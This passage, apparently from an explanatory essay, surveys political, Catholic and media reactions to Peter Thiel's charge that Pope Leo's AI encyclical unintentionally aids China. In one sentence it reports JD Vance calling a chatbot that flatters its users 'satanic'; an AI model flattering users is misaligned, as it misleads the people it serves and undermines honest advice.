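Reluctance to talk about the Pope can't be the explanation, because Vance called some of the Vatican's statements on immigration "troubling" on Fox News around the time of the Aspen session. He also said, "I don't see Pope Leo as an anti-capitalist", as quoted in Raw Story's *JD Vance's latest jab at Pope Leo falls on deaf ears* (2026). The article appeared on 1 July, a day before CNN's report, so he was probably not responding to Thiel. Still, his view is hard to reconcile with the claim that Leo is working for communists, except in Thiel's indirect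 sense.

Vance partly agrees with both Thiel and Leo about AI. At a summit in Paris in 2025, he told governments that the danger was excessive regulation. Hale calls this Thiel's argument, which is a stretch, since many people oppose heavy regulation without thinking that its supporters help Beijing. According to Hale's *Vance Defends Trump’s Mockery of Christ After Warning of the Golden Calf* (2026), Vance called a chatbot that flatters its users "satanic" in an interview posted on 31 August 2026. That is stronger language than Leo used about AI at the launch.

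Hale (2025), in *JD Vance's Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, reports that Thiel said in a leaked San Francisco lecture that he had urged Vance to ignore Leo on moral questions and simply pray for him. It is unclear whether Vance took the advice. When Vance's memoir came out in June, he told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that Thiel was "a very unorthodox Christian" with whom he sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed. He gave this noncommittal answer before Aspen.

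Vance's silence doesn't show that he agrees with Thiel. Hale describes him as the favourite for the 2028 Republican nomination, and a candidate would not want to choose between an important donor and a pope whom most American Catholics like. He may also have thought the remark was silly. Daniel Rober of Sacred Heart University told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel's influence on Catholics such as Vance "ought to inspire more concern than Thiel's own thought". This is a reasonable worry, because Vance, unlike Thiel, has power over AI policy. But it doesn't bear on whether Thiel is right about China.

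### Other politicians

The National Catholic Reporter's mid-July article on Thiel's charge quotes three Catholic commentators but no elected official's reaction. Some politicians responded to the encyclical or to the underlying question about China, and those responses are more useful for judging Thiel's argument than comments on his manners.

Trump shares Thiel's view of a slowdown and disagrees with Leo on the more basic question of whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify one. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, discussed the encyclical with Leo in August.

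Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who was ambassador in Washington until March 2026, is an expert on China. Two weeks after Aspen, he recommended *Magnifica Humanitas* on the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein's podcast. He called it "a great read about the essential dignity of the human person", according to Faggioli, who doesn't suggest that Rudd was replying to Thiel. Rudd is one of the people most likely to have noticed if the encyclical obviously helped Beijing, though he could admire it and still think it will have bad effects.

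### Catholic and conservative opinion

Hale is Leo's most persistent defender. His main objection to the Berlin interview is that Thiel "never quarreled with a single sentence" of the encyclical. This is a fair criticism of Thiel's reading, since he wrongly dismissed the letter as "anti-AI". But it doesn't refute Thiel's prediction about China, because the letter could do harm even if every sentence in it were true.

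Hale's own summary of the encyclical may help Thiel's case. He writes that Leo wants governments to set binding limits on AI, "above all on the battlefield", where one-sided restraint would do the most harm.

Hale also made the accusation sound worse than it was. In July he wrote that Thiel was telling festival audiences that the leader of Vance's faith "works for a communist government", without the qualifier "inadvertently" that CNN used. But in September he quoted Thiel's statement that Leo was not an agent and encouraged readers to watch the interview themselves.

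The academics who spoke to the National Catholic Reporter mostly discussed Thiel's way of thinking. Rober said Thiel's criticism should rest on "a reasonable assessment of Leo's actions". That is the right standard, but the Reporter does not quote him applying it to the race with China. He traced Thiel's ideas to mid-twentieth-century anticommunism, which had strong Catholic support. He thinks Francis and Leo have since moved Catholic political language towards opposing authoritarians of every kind, and that Thiel's anticommunism now sounds like "scapegoating of the left". Even if Rober is right, Leo could still help the CCP unintentionally.

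Faggioli's own article came closer to addressing one of Thiel's assumptions, that an American lead is good for the whole West. Faggioli doubts that the West still has such a common interest, and cites the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who said in July that Russia, China and the United States all posed strategic challenges to Europe. European Catholics who agree with Merz have less reason to want a pope to take America's side. But Faggioli's doubt doesn't affect the prediction that China would gain, and a European could distrust Washington and still greatly prefer American AI to Chinese AI.

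Faggioli considers Thiel more extreme than the mainstream Catholic right, so treating him as its spokesman would be a mistake. He does not name anyone on either side of the Catholic disagreement over the Vatican's approach to Xi. A Catholic who thinks Rome has trusted Beijing too much on the appointment of bishops could share Thiel's doubts about China and still consider "useful idiot" a slander.

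Several writers share parts of Thiel's concern, but in articles about other subjects. WORLD and Lonsdale were writing about the Antichrist, and Leavy was criticizing Amodei. The Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, sided with Leo. A conservative Catholic critique of the letter that showed which of Leo's requests would weaken the United States would challenge him much more seriously than Thiel's remarks in Aspen.

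### Left-wing and right-wing outlets

The left-leaning outlets focused more on Thiel than on China. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money called Thiel Vance's "puppet master" and described the Silicon Valley billionaires around Trump as "total lunatics who are convinced that they're profound thinkers", but it didn't respond to his reasoning. The Common Dreams article that Raw Story republished explained why Thiel thinks regulation would help China but didn't assess the argument. It then discussed his influence on Vance and a New York Times report that he was considering Argentina as another "Plan B" in case things went badly in the United States.

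Among right-wing outlets, The Gateway Pundit was more excited by the claim about Anthropic than by the attack on Leo, even though Trump dislikes the pope. At Breitbart, Nolan described the charge against Leo as Thiel's "most provocative statement" but neither endorsed nor rebutted it. He also reprinted a passage about the encyclical, according to which Leo considers the pursuit of uniformity "prone to tyrannical abuse". That is some evidence against the headline, because Leo is objecting to the kind of control that the CCP exercises.
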